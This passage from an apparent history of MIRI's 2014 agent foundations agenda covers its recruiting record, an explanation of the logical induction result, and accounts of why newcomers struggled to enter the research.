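| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Logic student, Berkeley | August 2016 | By July 2017 | 2015 fellows programme, then associate | |
| Abram Demski | AI researcher, doctoral student at USC | July 2013 | By July 2017 | MIRIx, workshops, then associate | June 2024 |
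| Vanessa Kosoy | Metaqube, a company | May 2015 | 2015, as paid associate | Workshop and forum | |
| Mihály Bárász | Mathematics master's, Budapest; Google | November 2012 | Accepted in 2015, then deferred | Workshops | |

The table leaves out Ryan Carey, a data scientist. That summer, MIRI (2016) announced Carey's appointment as an assistant research fellow, a junior post with a fixed term. Carey worked on machine learning.

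### Most of the hires knew MIRI before the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein wrote the agenda, so they cannot have joined MIRI because of it. According to a staff profile in an overview of MIRI, Soares was the primary author of most of it only eight months after he arrived from Google.

The four hires of 2015 all came in the year after the agenda was published, which makes them look more like a response to it, but three of them, LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch, were already on the roster for April 2013, about twenty months before it appeared. LaVictoire had since worked on programs that cooperate by finding proofs, Taylor had been doing research with MIRI in her spare time, and Critch had co-founded CFAR. Garrabrant, the fourth, first appears on a roster after the agenda came out, but he had visited MIRI's office four months before it did.

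MIRI's recruits joined a median of about two years after their first workshop, counting Benson-Tilsen from the fellows programme instead. Soares took four months and Herreshoff more than four years. If people who discovered MIRI through the agenda took as long, few of them would have joined before the end of 2016, so the hires of 2017 are a fairer test of the agenda than those of 2015.

Herreshoff, Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen joined as research fellows in 2017. Herreshoff had been at the first workshop in 2012, and MIRI introduced him as one of its earliest collaborators. Demski had first come in July 2013. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen are the only two of the ten whose earliest known dealings with MIRI came after the agenda.

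Even Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen may have known of MIRI before the agenda appeared. Eisenstat was organising a local group in Waterloo by February 2015, about two months after its release, so his interest may well have predated it. Benson-Tilsen already wanted to contribute when he came to the fellows programme that July.

People may have met MIRI before they first appeared on a roster. The known earlier contacts were mostly through Less Wrong. Soares prepared with the list of courses that Louie Helm had posted there. Garrabrant was writing on the site by June 2013 and met Demski through its Los Angeles meetup. If the others also read the site before their first workshop, even more of the recruiting happened before the agenda.

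MIRI's April 2013 workshop was by far its most productive for hiring. Of the eleven guests, MIRI later hired five as research fellows, offered a job to a sixth, Bárász, and took on a seventh, Stuart Armstrong, as a paid associate. The 2015 introductory workshops brought in 35 people who were new to MIRI workshops. By July 2017, two of them, Garrabrant and Eisenstat, were research fellows.

This comparison is biased against the later workshops. The 2013 guests had twice as long to join, and three of them had already spent a week working with MIRI at the first workshop. People can also find out in three weeks whether they work well together, while three days is barely enough to teach a topic. But the difference is large enough to suggest that MIRI found its staff mostly by working with a small group for a long time.

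### How far they matched the people MIRI wanted

Seven of the ten had trained in mathematics or logic, and LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant had doctorates in mathematics. In that sense the recruiting succeeded, but none of the ten left a faculty post to join MIRI. Soares, Herreshoff and Eisenstat came from Google, and most of the others were finishing degrees or had recently worked in industry. MIRI had wanted more experienced researchers since 2013, but it mostly hired people at the start of their careers.

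Bárász came closest to Muehlhauser's description of a "superhero mathematician". He had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had been to four of MIRI's first seven workshops and was the lead author of its paper on cooperating programs. MIRI expected him to join in the autumn of 2015, and then in 2016. In a question-and-answer session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) still said that two research fellows, Bárász and Demski, had "signed on". Demski did join, but Bárász is not among the four new full-time researchers named in MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

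Someone at the same session asked what made an ideal MIRI researcher. Taylor described a person who could take a difficult philosophical problem and break off parts of it to formalise. Soares added that such a person would have their own view of what it takes to align an AI, and would not just work on "whatever problems catch their eye". This is a demanding standard for people recruited with a list of problems, because a mathematician who picked an interesting question from the agenda and solved it would have been useful to MIRI but would not have met it.

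### Garrabrant's path

Garrabrant started with a question of his own, how to combine different probabilities for the same event, and wrote his first Less Wrong post about it. He recalls in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he wanted an agent that could keep separate beliefs about two facts and merge them if it discovered that the facts were logically equivalent. This led to the scheme he and Demski took up in the Los Angeles group.

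They had given the scheme up by the time they visited MIRI in August 2014, and Garrabrant turned to the Benford test instead.

At his first workshop, in May 2015, the organisers set aside time for writing posts for MIRI's new forum. This led him to make writing posts a large part of how he kept himself motivated, and other people could build on them while his paper was still unfinished.

Around then Garrabrant noticed that his algorithm for the Benford test might never settle on a probability for a single statement. Demski's older method did settle on logically consistent values, but nobody had shown that it learned frequencies. Garrabrant rewrote his algorithm so that he could describe the two methods in the same terms, and decided to look for one method that could both settle on consistent values and learn frequencies.

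He made his first noticeable progress at the fellows programme in July. He defined "inductive coherence", a stricter version of the requirement that probabilities eventually become consistent. It was meant to make them behave sensibly earlier. He had no algorithm that satisfied it, but Fallenstein found one a couple of months later by modifying Demski's method.

In November, at a seminar in Berkeley, Garrabrant presented a cleaner way to pass the Benford test. It combined many hypotheses, each of which could "sleep", or make no prediction, on days when its prediction would not be useful. In January 2016, by then a full-time employee, he passed a harder version of the test using a lemma Taylor had proved for another purpose.

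The next month he thought of testing the probabilities against gamblers, and Taylor was the first to see that the idea would work if the gamblers' bets changed continuously as the prices changed. MIRI's researchers then spent six months tidying the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public.

Garrabrant supplied the central idea, but he used Demski's method and Taylor's lemma to reach it, and he needed Taylor's help again at the end. He might have found the idea as a postdoc in combinatorics, but it seems much less likely that he would have had colleagues there who could work out the core of the proof with him the same day.

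### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a market in mathematical statements. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of ten cents represents a probability of 0.1. A separate program slowly proves theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices every day.

Traders buy and sell shares at these prices, using any strategy that a reasonably fast program can compute. A program is reasonably fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its task. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

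This one condition covers both halves of the problem about the digits of π. Suppose "the digit is 7" costs 10 cents and "the program will halt" costs 95 cents, but they can't both be true. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.05 and pays out at most $1. If the reasoner kept mispricing pairs like this, the trader could make five cents on each pair forever, so the prices of such pairs must stop adding up to noticeably more than $1.

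The same reasoning applies to frequencies. If the reasoner kept charging 15 cents for "this digit is 7", a trader could sell a share for one digit after another and pay out only about ten cents on average. The price therefore has to approach ten cents, provided that the digits are spread evenly and no fast program can predict them. Similarly, a trader who noticed that programs of a certain kind halt only when some digit is 3 would keep selling their 95-cent shares until those prices also fell to about ten cents, an answer that neither of MIRI's earlier algorithms could reach.

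It remains to show that suitable prices exist. Take a single statement and a single trader, who buys T(p) shares when the price is p. A negative T(p) means that the trader sells. The trader gains T(p) × (1 − p) if the statement is true and −T(p) × p if it is false. The reasoner needs a price at which neither amount is positive:

1. If the trader would still buy at a price of 1, the reasoner sets the price at 1. The trader then pays $1 for something worth at most $1.
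2. If the trader would still sell at a price of 0, the reasoner sets the price at 0, and the trader gives shares away for nothing.
3. Otherwise T(0) is zero or positive and T(1) is zero or negative. If T changes continuously, there is a price at which T(p) = 0 and the trader does nothing.

The third step fails for a trader who buys one share whenever the price is below 60 cents and sells one whenever it is 60 cents or more, because every price gives this trader a chance of profit. Taylor's observation about continuity is relevant here because Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such sudden switches. A permitted trader might buy a full share at 55 cents, buy gradually less as the price rises, and sell a full share at 65 cents. The reasoner can set the price at 60 cents, where this trader neither buys nor sells.

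With many statements, the reasoner has to find all the prices at once. A reader explains in the comments on Yuan's introduction that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. The theorem says that any continuous rule for moving points within a solid cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a list of prices, and the rule raises the prices of what the trader is buying and lowers the prices of what the trader is selling, keeping every price between 0 and 1. At a point that doesn't move, the trader has no profitable trade.

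The last step handles infinitely many traders. The algorithm merges them into one "trading firm". It cuts each trader off before its losses exceed a budget and gives later traders on the list smaller and smaller stakes, which limits the firm's total losses. If any one trader could make unlimited profits, the profits on its stake would eventually outweigh all those losses, and the firm would make unlimited profits too. But the reasoner chooses its prices each day so that the firm gains almost nothing, and the permitted gains shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so no trader can exploit the reasoner.

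A logical inductor can also hold beliefs about its own beliefs. One example is the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. On a sequence of such statements, one for each day, the prices approach 50 cents, and the self-reference causes no contradiction.

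Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This resembles the agenda's problem of trusting a more capable successor, but is easier, because the later reasoner runs the same algorithm and has only had more time.

### What it leaves out

The guarantees apply only in the long run. A reasoner that misprices a single statement loses only a little money, so the condition allows a badly wrong probability for any particular digit of π. Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long it takes for good behaviour to appear. Their algorithm also wastes computing power and has no way to focus on particular questions. They call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

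David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, raised a different doubt in the discussion under Yuan's post. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture because of an analogy. They became confident in the Poincaré conjecture after William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture and found evidence for the rest of that conjecture, although the evidence did not bear directly on the Poincaré conjecture itself. Corfield thought such reasoned belief was among the most interesting parts of the subject, and he expected logical induction to be of little help with it.

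Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor does learn some analogies. If a fast program can list two series of statements that are usually true or false together, the inductor's prices for one series will come to track its prices for the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies come as neatly matched lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed and added that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some fast procedure, one of the traders is already using it, and the inductor must do at least as well in the end. That is true, but it doesn't show what the procedure is, which Corfield wanted to know.

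The computer scientist Scott Aaronson brought the paper to a wider audience in *Stuff That's Happened* (2016). He called the paper sophisticated and hoped that mathematicians, logicians and computer scientists would give it the attention it deserved. Readers of his blog had often asked how anyone could assign a probability to a distant digit of π.

One of them, the physicist Matt Leifer, thought the paper addressed a pseudo-problem. The usual argument for the laws of probability says that a rational agent never accepts a bet that is certain to lose. Leifer took this to mean bets that the agent *believes* are certain to lose, so a mathematician can be unsure of a theorem without being irrational. This reading removes the contradiction between ordinary probability and uncertainty about mathematics. But it also lets the mathematician give the digit 7 a probability of 0.9, and MIRI wanted to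 know what was wrong with doing so.

### The agenda's best return on recruiting

In 2015 Soares named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In 2016 he said at MIRI's question-and-answer session that logical induction was serious progress on two of them, "maybe three". He was judging his own organisation's work, on a paper he had co-written. Still, the paper answered a question MIRI had posed at the start of 2016, whether a single method could both follow the rules of logic and learn frequencies.

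"Logical Induction" was entirely the work of recruits, none of whom had been on MIRI's staff before April 2014. Soares, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant were research fellows hired since then, and Benson-Tilsen was a research associate. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had attended the 2015 fellows programme. No other result of the period involved so many people whom MIRI had recruited in different ways, or made so much progress on a problem in its agenda.

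In its review of 2015, MIRI reported more progress than it had expected on logical uncertainty and realistic world-models, about as much as expected on decision theory, Vingean reflection and value specification, and less than expected on corrigibility. It had hoped for only modest results on logical uncertainty. The differences may be partly because some problems were more tractable than others, as MIRI suspected with corrigibility. But they also match the people MIRI found, since Garrabrant, Demski and Kosoy all worked on logical uncertainty.

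Kosoy developed a separate theory of "optimal estimators", algorithms that approximate the answers to hard questions so well that no other fast algorithm can do appreciably better. Paying an associate like Kosoy was a cheap way for MIRI to get a large body of work without hiring someone full-time.

The agenda deserves less credit for Garrabrant than his success might suggest, because he was already working on logical uncertainty a year before Soares and Fallenstein listed it as an open problem. MIRI gave him the visit in August 2014, a salary and people to work with. Eisenstat is a better example of the independent route that Soares's research guide recommended. He answered questions raised at a workshop, posted his results on the forum and joined the staff two years later.

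### The research team after 2016

The new researchers also changed what MIRI worked on. Taylor led the second agenda, on machine learning, and by October 2016 MIRI was dividing its research time between that agenda and the 2014 one. Soares called this a natural result of hiring people with their own views of the problem. Taylor and LaVictoire, the two researchers who had attended all four machine learning workshops, left in the first half of 2017. MIRI told supporters that it had changed its priorities to reflect the departures and the four arrivals.

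By the end of that year MIRI had spent less than planned because more researchers had left than it expected (MIRI 2017). It now hoped to hire about ten people in two years, most of them software engineers, and thought engineers would be easier to find than pure researchers who could work independently. One of its first two engineers, Nick Tarleton, had been at the 2015 fellows programme. The other, Jesse Liptrap, had a doctorate in mathematics, but MIRI hired him to help run experiments.

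The agent foundations team lasted until June 2024. MIRI announced in its newsletter that Garrabrant and the others would be "parting ways" with it to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of a change of strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

By then MIRI had largely given up technical research. It dates the end of its research period to about 2022, and MIRI (2025) describes its main work since then as warning about the race to build superintelligent AI. Soares, who wrote most of the agenda, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky in 2025.

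### Guests who did safety research elsewhere

More guests at the 2015 introductory workshops built careers in AI safety outside MIRI than inside it. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Demski became research fellows at MIRI. Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Jacob Hilton, Owain Evans and János Kramár became safety researchers elsewhere.

All five were still working on AI safety in 2025. Leike had led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in 2024 to do the same. Krakovna and Kramár were at Google DeepMind, where Kramár studied the inner workings of neural networks. Hilton, formerly of OpenAI, was running the Alignment Research Center, and Evans was running Truthful AI, which studies honesty and unexpected behaviour in language models. Both organisations are nonprofits in Berkeley.

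Their attendance does not show that the workshops caused any of this. MIRI invited people already interested in its problems, who were more likely than most to end up in AI safety anyway. The dates support this for at least two of the five. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and first came to a MIRI workshop in June 2015. Evans first came at the end of August 2015, after Bensinger had announced in July that Evans and Taylor had won $227,212 for research on how an AI could learn people's preferences from their often irrational behaviour. That was nearly as much as MIRI received from the same funder for its whole agenda.

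The case for some influence is strongest for Leike. He attended the Oxford workshop in November 2013 as a student at Freiburg. When he next attended a workshop, in June 2015, he was at the Australian National University, working with Marcus Hutter. He then wrote a paper with Taylor and Fallenstein, who had been at both workshops. The paper solved an old puzzle in game theory.

Players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other if each gives some probability to the strategies the others are using. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth", and it is hard to meet. A player who considers every strategy in a large set and responds as well as possible usually ends up with a strategy too complicated to be in the set. Other players who consider only that set will then give this strategy no probability.

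The solution uses "reflective oracles", which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had developed for MIRI's work on agents that reason about equally powerful agents. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random in such borderline cases. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, the players can include one another among the possibilities they consider.

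According to MIRI's review, the paper showed that players who simply maximise their expected payoff can come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Leike therefore used at least one idea from MIRI's research to produce a valuable result. At OpenAI and Anthropic, he later worked on training large neural networks, a subject the agenda hardly covers.

Hilton's later work, at the Alignment Research Center, is closer to the agenda. He attended the Oxford workshop in 2013 and one on logical uncertainty in May 2015, while at the University of Leeds. The center works on a form of logical uncertainty: how to estimate what a neural network will do from its structure, without running it on every input or proving anything about it. But Paul Christiano, who founded the center, had long worked on the problem, so Hilton could have learned of it without attending any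 workshop.

Kramár and Krakovna both returned in August 2016 for MIRI's first workshop on machine learning, a subject closer to their later work. MIRI announced in 2018 that Krakovna had become one of its research advisors. Ethan Perez, who later did safety research at Anthropic, came to the fourth machine learning workshop in April 2017 from Rice University.

MIRI could have tested the effect of its workshops by tracking the applicants it judged promising who did not attend. In 2013 there were 37 of these, out of 60 promising applicants. If many of them went into AI safety anyway, the workshops probably changed little. Finding that hardly any did would suggest that the workshops may have mattered a good deal, but it could also mean that MIRI had given places to the keenest applicants first.

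Christiano attended five of MIRI's first seven workshops and helped prove some of its early results, but he never joined. In 2016, Soares explained that the two of them disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled theory of how it reasons. Soares thought this was one of the main reasons they worked on different problems, and Christiano agreed. By November 2017, Christiano was at OpenAI, and MIRI held a workshop to compare its agenda with his approach to alignment.

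## Why newcomers found the problems hard to enter

By mid-2014, after seven research workshops, MIRI had learned that newcomers to its research found it difficult to contribute. It concluded that they needed better tutorials and more time to think. For the rest of the year, it planned to do new research mostly with people who already knew the problems, at workshops for veterans or by inviting individual researchers to visit for a few days. Newcomers might get separate workshops of a day or two, with lectures and questions but no attempt at new results.

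MIRI also considered offering prizes, such as one for the best entry in a tournament between programs that can read each other's source code and another for a certain kind of solution to the Löbian obstacle. Both would have suited outsiders, because a tournament produces a ranking and a logician can check a proof. A prize for a theory of logical counterfactuals would have been much harder to judge, since nobody could say what the winning entry had to do.

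In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI used to require an "extremely close fit" in research taste from its hires, and that it had known how to speed up its research only with an unusual breed of mathematician. He was announcing a new line of research that could also use software engineers, so he had some reason to exaggerate the contrast. But his description fits the hiring record, since MIRI's research fellows typically joined about two years after their first workshop.

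MIRI allowed for this difficulty when hiring. Malo Bourgon told an interviewer that everyone MIRI hired first went through a period of lower commitment, for example in a local group or on the research forum. Attending a workshop was usually essential, and part-time contract work might follow. Bourgon also said that people did not need to understand the whole research guide before they started. A better sign was that they understood one problem and were starting to have new ideas about it. This was a sensible way to choose staff, but it meant that applicants had to spend months on the problems before they knew whether they were any good at them.

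### The prerequisites

The research guide helped people decide what to read. When Soares announced it on Less Wrong in November 2014, one reader commented in the *MIRI Research Guide* discussion that they had been "a bit lost about where to start" when they previously tried to read MIRI's papers.

Newcomers also had to work out how much of a textbook they needed. Louie Helm's older list had included a book on model theory, which studies how formal statements relate to the structures that make them true. Soares removed it because it was "rather brutal" and the research on trusting successors needed only about two chapters of it. A beginner working alone could not have known that and might have spent months on the rest. The reader who had been lost also recommended a book on homotopy type theory, a new approach to the foundations of mathematics. Soares thought it was a fine choice but warned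 that it tended to lead people off into homotopy.

The guide required little of what AI programmers already knew. One programmer, who was trying to build a general AI at home in their spare time, complained that it left out even the standard AI textbook. The programmer called themselves MIRI's nightmare scenario, yet found its work "absolutely without value" to them. Soares replied that knowing about modern AI was useful but not necessary for understanding the open problems.

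The programmer then used an example from that textbook to argue that MIRI should study theory and practical designs together. Suppose a computer is looking for a route to a goal k steps away, with b choices at each step. If it searches forwards from the start, it may have to examine about bᵏ possibilities. If it also searches backwards from the goal and the two searches meet in the middle, it examines about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten choices at each of six steps, the two-way search examines about two thousand possibilities instead of a million.

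Soares answered that MIRI was still looking for the goal, and that nobody could search for a friendly design, from either end, until someone had formally defined "friendly". He added that he would not discourage anyone from trying another approach, and that MIRI, with only three researchers, could not try everything itself. His answer was consistent, but it left an experienced AI programmer with no work to do except learning logic.

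Alex Turner, a doctoral student in Oregon, took that route. He remembered little formal mathematics when he began working through the guide in early 2018, and for a while he read about a textbook a month. The first, on set theory, took him just over a week, including three hours stuck on the proof of one lemma. He worried that without a teacher he might be setting his standards too low, and would discover this only at a MIRIx workshop. Two years later he failed an interview question on school calculus, then went back to studying algebraic topology. He had been forgetting most of the definitions and theorems he read.

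In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner called much of this effort to catch up a mistake. He had felt that he owed a debt until he knew as much as the researchers he admired. He also admitted that a list of subjects comforted him, because he would have felt adrift without one. A danger of any reading list for a field without settled questions is that the student always has something to do other than research.

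Soares's own case shows that a newcomer could learn the prerequisites. In January 2014 he wrote in *The mechanics of my recent productivity* that he had begun studying mathematics only five months earlier, and he joined MIRI's staff that April. Many of the early workshop guests had doctorates and knew far more mathematics than he did, but Muehlhauser was disappointed by how little independent work the guests did afterwards. For people like them, the main obstacles must have been something other than a lack of mathematical knowledge.

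### Results that were hard to find

Mathematicians entering a new field usually start with its published papers. Many of MIRI's results were in forum posts and technical reports, and some existed only in its researchers' heads.

By 2018, the problems were hard to enter partly because MIRI had decided not to publish new research by default and Soares was spending little time on papers. In the *2018 Update*, he wrote that he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, the agenda's question of how an agent can trust its successors. He said in a footnote that a paper describing the solution would be out "soon", then added, "Or, at least, eventually." A student who had chosen that problem from the agenda could have spent a year on it when MIRI already considered it solved.

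Soares's guide was also going out of date. By March 2019, a note at the top said it had been only lightly updated since 2015. MIRI now sent readers interested in theory to "Embedded Agency", a newer introduction, and to its field guide for local groups. For a specific set of problems to work on, it suggested Garrabrant's exercises on fixed-point theorems, the kind of theorem used in logical induction. It told programmers who wanted engineering jobs at MIRI that they did not need to know any of its research.

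In January 2022 someone trying to enter the field listed the remaining obstacles in *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*. A machine learning researcher can submit a paper and get an expert review, which other employers also value. Someone working on MIRI's problems could post on a forum and collect upvotes, but these depended too much on how popular or accessible the post was. The writer thought most people would need enough savings to live on for three to twelve months while they tried to prove themselves. Those who failed would have learned little that anyone else would pay for.

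A commenter who had summarised almost all of MIRI's recent major public writing for a newsletter doubted that the lack of formal papers was the problem, and said there was less public work to summarise than in machine learning. Another commenter noted that academics already studied some of the same objects under other names. For instance, mathematicians knew Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. A specialist in Chu spaces could easily have missed MIRI's work on them, and a newcomer who knew only MIRI's term could have missed the existing literature.

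The 2022 complaints are about a time when MIRI published less and offered fewer workshops than in 2015. Newcomers in the agenda's first year had six supporting papers, an active forum and a summer of events, but even then there was no ordinary career path apart from the few jobs at MIRI.

### No theorem waiting to be proved

Someone who had read everything might still have had no definite question to answer. Soares described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He recalled that at ten he was confused about what happens when one subtracts infinity from both sides of the equation 8 + ∞ = ∞. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, and by twenty Soares could learn them without being as good a mathematician as their inventors.

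Soares gave an example of a question that was still at the earlier stage. A program that plays Go considers only the board, so it seems to pose little danger of taking over the world, however much computing power it has. Some of the difficulties of alignment appear only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. Ancient people reasoned well about the world without knowing that the equations of physics existed, so a system can do so without including the true laws of physics among the possibilities it considers. Perhaps the system must contain a small model of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as one when a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused.

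As in the agenda's decision theory, a mathematician has to settle on a definition before there is anything to prove. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he spends his time reading mathematics, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, but that researchers have not settled which mathematical objects to study. He thinks this is one reason many people do not "get" the field. They ask what experiments he plans to run, and he has no good answer because he believes he lacks understanding, not data.

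Altair compared the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation. Once Turing had found the right definition of a computer, people could prove a great deal about computers without building any. In a long reply, a critic objected that computation may be unusually easy to define neatly, and that nobody knows whether agency is equally easy to define. The critic also thought that Altair could test his ideas on people and existing AI systems. The critic had found practically every attempt to explain agent foundations on Less Wrong unsatisfying, and blamed the subject more than the writers.

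Even the concepts that the agenda took for granted might have to change. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. The agenda used utility functions to state the shutdown problem, among others. Yet one reader was surprised to learn from the research guide that many people expected to have to give up this framework. Soares explained in the comments that he gave this a probability of about 15%, partly because nobody had yet defined corrigibility. Another reader pointed out that someone might work for years on friendliness within the framework while AI researchers elsewhere discovered that it was fundamentally flawed.

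Some people who came for the mathematics were disappointed. In the comments on *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, a former research associate recalled joining the institute when it was still called the Singularity Institute, hoping to do mathematical work on decision theory. They found less of the kind they liked than they had expected. They also could not keep up with the many emails about saving the world while working at Google, and they left later that year. The agenda, which came out well after that, would have given them clearer problems to choose from.

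### Knowing which answers counted

When a problem has no agreed definition, researchers need some other way to tell whether they are making progress. MIRI's researchers relied on what Soares called research taste, which outsiders found hard to learn from documents.

One reason was that the purpose of the work was unclear. In 2020 Issa Rice tried to summarise the public debate about highly reliable agent design, the largest part of the agenda, and found that even the point of disagreement was uncertain. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* describes three things the research might be for. It might only make people less confused about reasoning, which would help them notice and fix safety problems. It might produce a theory precise enough for someone to build a safe agent from scratch, or one that could predict the behaviour of any agent, including one someone else had built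 with machine learning.

Rice found statements by MIRI's staff that supported the first interpretation. Demski, for example, did not believe there was a true decision theory to discover, but thought AI safety was fairly hopeless while people remained so confused about decisions. Other statements seemed to fit the second interpretation. How to judge a result depends heavily on which interpretation is right. Logical induction is a success if the aim is to be less confused about uncertainty in mathematics, but it doesn't provide a practical way to predict what a particular neural network will do.

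A critic of the research wrote in the comments that they had more than once attacked a claim and later learned that MIRI's researchers did not depend on it. Because MIRI's position was unclear, the critic had to work out what it was before criticising it. A newcomer hoping to contribute would have had the same trouble.

Working directly with MIRI's researchers did not always remove this difficulty. In September 2022, Thomas Kwa joined a small team at MIRI that Soares loosely mentored. The team studied how idealised goal-directed systems think, a later project than the 2014 agenda, but *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes similar difficulties. The team spent most of its time examining problems and dropping them after a few days or months, once it had decided that they were either intractable or not what it wanted.

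Soares taught the team to look for two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is impossible. They would then study concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict disappeared. He met with them for about four hours a day, one week out of every six. Between those weeks, they had little way of knowing whether they were on the right track.

Kwa became frustrated and asked Soares what other research he would approve of. They came up with two ideas. One was to build a system with understandable inner workings that could solve Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares had only meant that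 they might not be completely useless if Kwa was enthusiastic about them.

Soares also kept many of his ideas from the team because he feared they could help people build more powerful AI, so the team was trying to learn his way of thinking without knowing much of what he thought. Kwa would have liked to be given well-defined computer science problems, but recognised that the project's purpose was to find them. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, and said the year had taught them to think more concretely about how minds work. A teammate who joined in May 2023 thought Kwa's account was somewhat too negative. Kwa moved on to look for projects with better feedback.

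Turner had the opposite problem, because he got plenty of feedback from a different audience. His early research was on impact measures, which are close to the agenda's problem of domesticity. One of his methods had an agent preserve its ability to pursue a single random goal, which was enough to make it behave cautiously in complicated environments. By the end of his doctorate, his papers had twice earned a spotlight at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

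By 2022 he considered that method pointless for aligning advanced AI, though he was still proud of it. He thought he had stayed with familiar problems because proving new theorems felt good. In 2019 Daniel Filan, a researcher at Berkeley, had suggested he draw up a picture of the whole alignment problem, but he put it off because he thought he should read more papers first. A commenter who had also given up on impact measures thought he was too critical of his other work, on why AI systems might seek power, because it had helped persuade machine learning researchers that alignment is difficult.

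Turner is a success by most standards. He taught himself much of the mathematics, won recognition for his research and became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. But he came to doubt that he had worked on the right questions, even though conference reviewers had liked his results.

### Could MIRI have made the problems easier to enter?

The most thorough defence of MIRI came in a reply to the 2022 list of obstacles. The commenter attributed the difficulties to the research rather than to MIRI's recruiting, because the field was "preparadigmatic". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, who held that an established science has a paradigm, a shared set of problems and methods. In alignment, the commenter argued, nobody yet knew which concepts to use, what to teach or how to judge the results, and any standards researchers simply picked would probably be wrong. Newcomers therefore had to work these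 things out for themselves, and a training programme that spared them the effort would select people unsuited to the job.

Soares had made a related point about Michael Faraday, who discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism through intuition but could pass it on only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and expressed the same ideas in three lines. If MIRI's researchers were in Faraday's position, their recruits had to read the equivalent of his notes. The example persuasively illustrates how long it can take to state ideas clearly, but Faraday's intuitions were mostly right, and confused work that never led anywhere would have looked much the same at the time.

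Commenters on the 2026 retrospective had a similar exchange. One thought intelligence was probably too complicated for simple theories like those of physics. Another replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that it is hard to tell a messy subject from one that nobody understands yet. The second commenter conceded that some fields have stayed messy.

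This defence explains why the agenda had so few ready-made theorems to prove, and partly explains why its standards were unwritten. It does not explain why a solution to one of its main problems went unpublished, or why beginners had to guess which textbook chapters to read. The 2022 list's author also pointed out that some of the obstacles selected for people who had savings or already lived near San Francisco, rather than for originality. Philosophy has no agreed methods either, but its teachers introduce students to a range of views and hope that something inspires them. Another commenter had suggested to people at MIRI that it set up an apprenticeship similar to a doctorate, but had met with little interest.

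Expecting newcomers to find their own way could also stop them from starting. *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research* complains that people on Less Wrong were encouraged to work out how to align a superintelligence from scratch. It describes being unable to do this and ending up doing either no research or something only loosely related, and it says building on what other people had already discovered is better. The complaint is about the site's culture and not the 2014 agenda, which did at least give people somewhere to begin.

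Kwa was sceptical of the idea of preparadigmatic research. After reading Kuhn, Kwa concluded that a paradigm is just an approach that catches on because it solves problems for many people, including some who started with a different approach. Kwa therefore thought researchers should solve the problems they think are important, then try to solve other people's, and not worry too much about whether their field has a paradigm.

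Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, offered a different reason to value obscure problems. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Suppose an AI has two unsolved safety problems. Its developers understand the first and will not release the AI until it appears to be solved, but they have never noticed the second. Solving the first problem brings the release forward while the second remains open. Making the second problem legible would give the developers another reason to wait, and Dai considered this almost as good as solving it. Dai added that illegible problems are also likely to be neglected, because researchers and funders probably overlook them too.

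Several readers doubted that developers would wait even for problems they understood. One noted that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Others wanted examples of illegible problems. Dai also offered a counterargument, based on Paul Christiano's views, that people may need to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, to gain the skills for a less legible one.

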